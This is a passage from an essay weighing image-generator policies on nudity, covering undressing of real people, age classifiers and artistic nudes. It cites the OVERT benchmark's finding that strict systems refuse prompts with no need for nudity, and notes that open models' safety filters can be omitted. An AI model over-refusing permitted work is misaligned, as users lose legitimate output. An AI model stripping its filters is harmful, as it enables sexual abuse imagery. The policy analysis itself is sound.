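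This is a good argument for refusing to undress people in photographs, but not for refusing every nude. A service can block sexual edits of uploaded pictures and still generate nudes of invented figures from text prompts. A prompt can also name or describe a real person, so the output check would also have to look for recognisable likenesses, which becomes more important as the pictures become more realistic.

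Age is harder to deal with because the service has to consider the apparent age of the figure as well as the age of the user, and an invented figure has no actual age to check. In a letter to a US senator about its video generator Sora, OpenAI said it used a classifier to predict whether a video would show someone under 18 and, if so, applied much stricter thresholds to sexual content. Such a classifier will sometimes mistake a young adult for a minor. Given the harm and the law, a company has good reason to accept those mistakes and refuse the request, even if it allows artistic nudes of adults.

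A strict rule is also easier to enforce, because software can detect bare skin more reliably than it can judge an image's purpose. But *OVERT* suggests that strict systems also refuse to make pictures with no obvious need for nudity, and the hijab test suggests that a rule about skin can permit edits that violate someone's dignity. A company that adopted a strict rule would still need rules about consent.

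Supporters of an exception for artistic nudes can argue that artists, teachers and historians have ordinary uses for pictures of naked bodies. They can add that refusals by the large services do little to stop people who want pornography, because openly released generators rarely refuse. In *OVERT*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a safety filter refused only 16.5% of the harmful sexual prompts, and someone who runs the model privately can leave the filter out.

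The usual reply is that refusals by mainstream services probably prevent some abuse, because many people who would never install an image generator could still type a request under a photograph on X. This is convincing for pictures of real people but much less so for life drawings, where it is unclear what abuse a refusal would prevent.

The arguments therefore support allowing visibly non-sexual nudes of invented adults, with strict limits on real people and on anyone who might look under 18. The arguments about erotic art are more evenly balanced. A user who requests an explicit print in the style of Hokusai may have a serious artistic purpose, but the service can't verify that, and the picture would be sexual either way. A company that wanted to allow such pictures would have to permit some sexual content for adults in general, and would need an age check it trusted.
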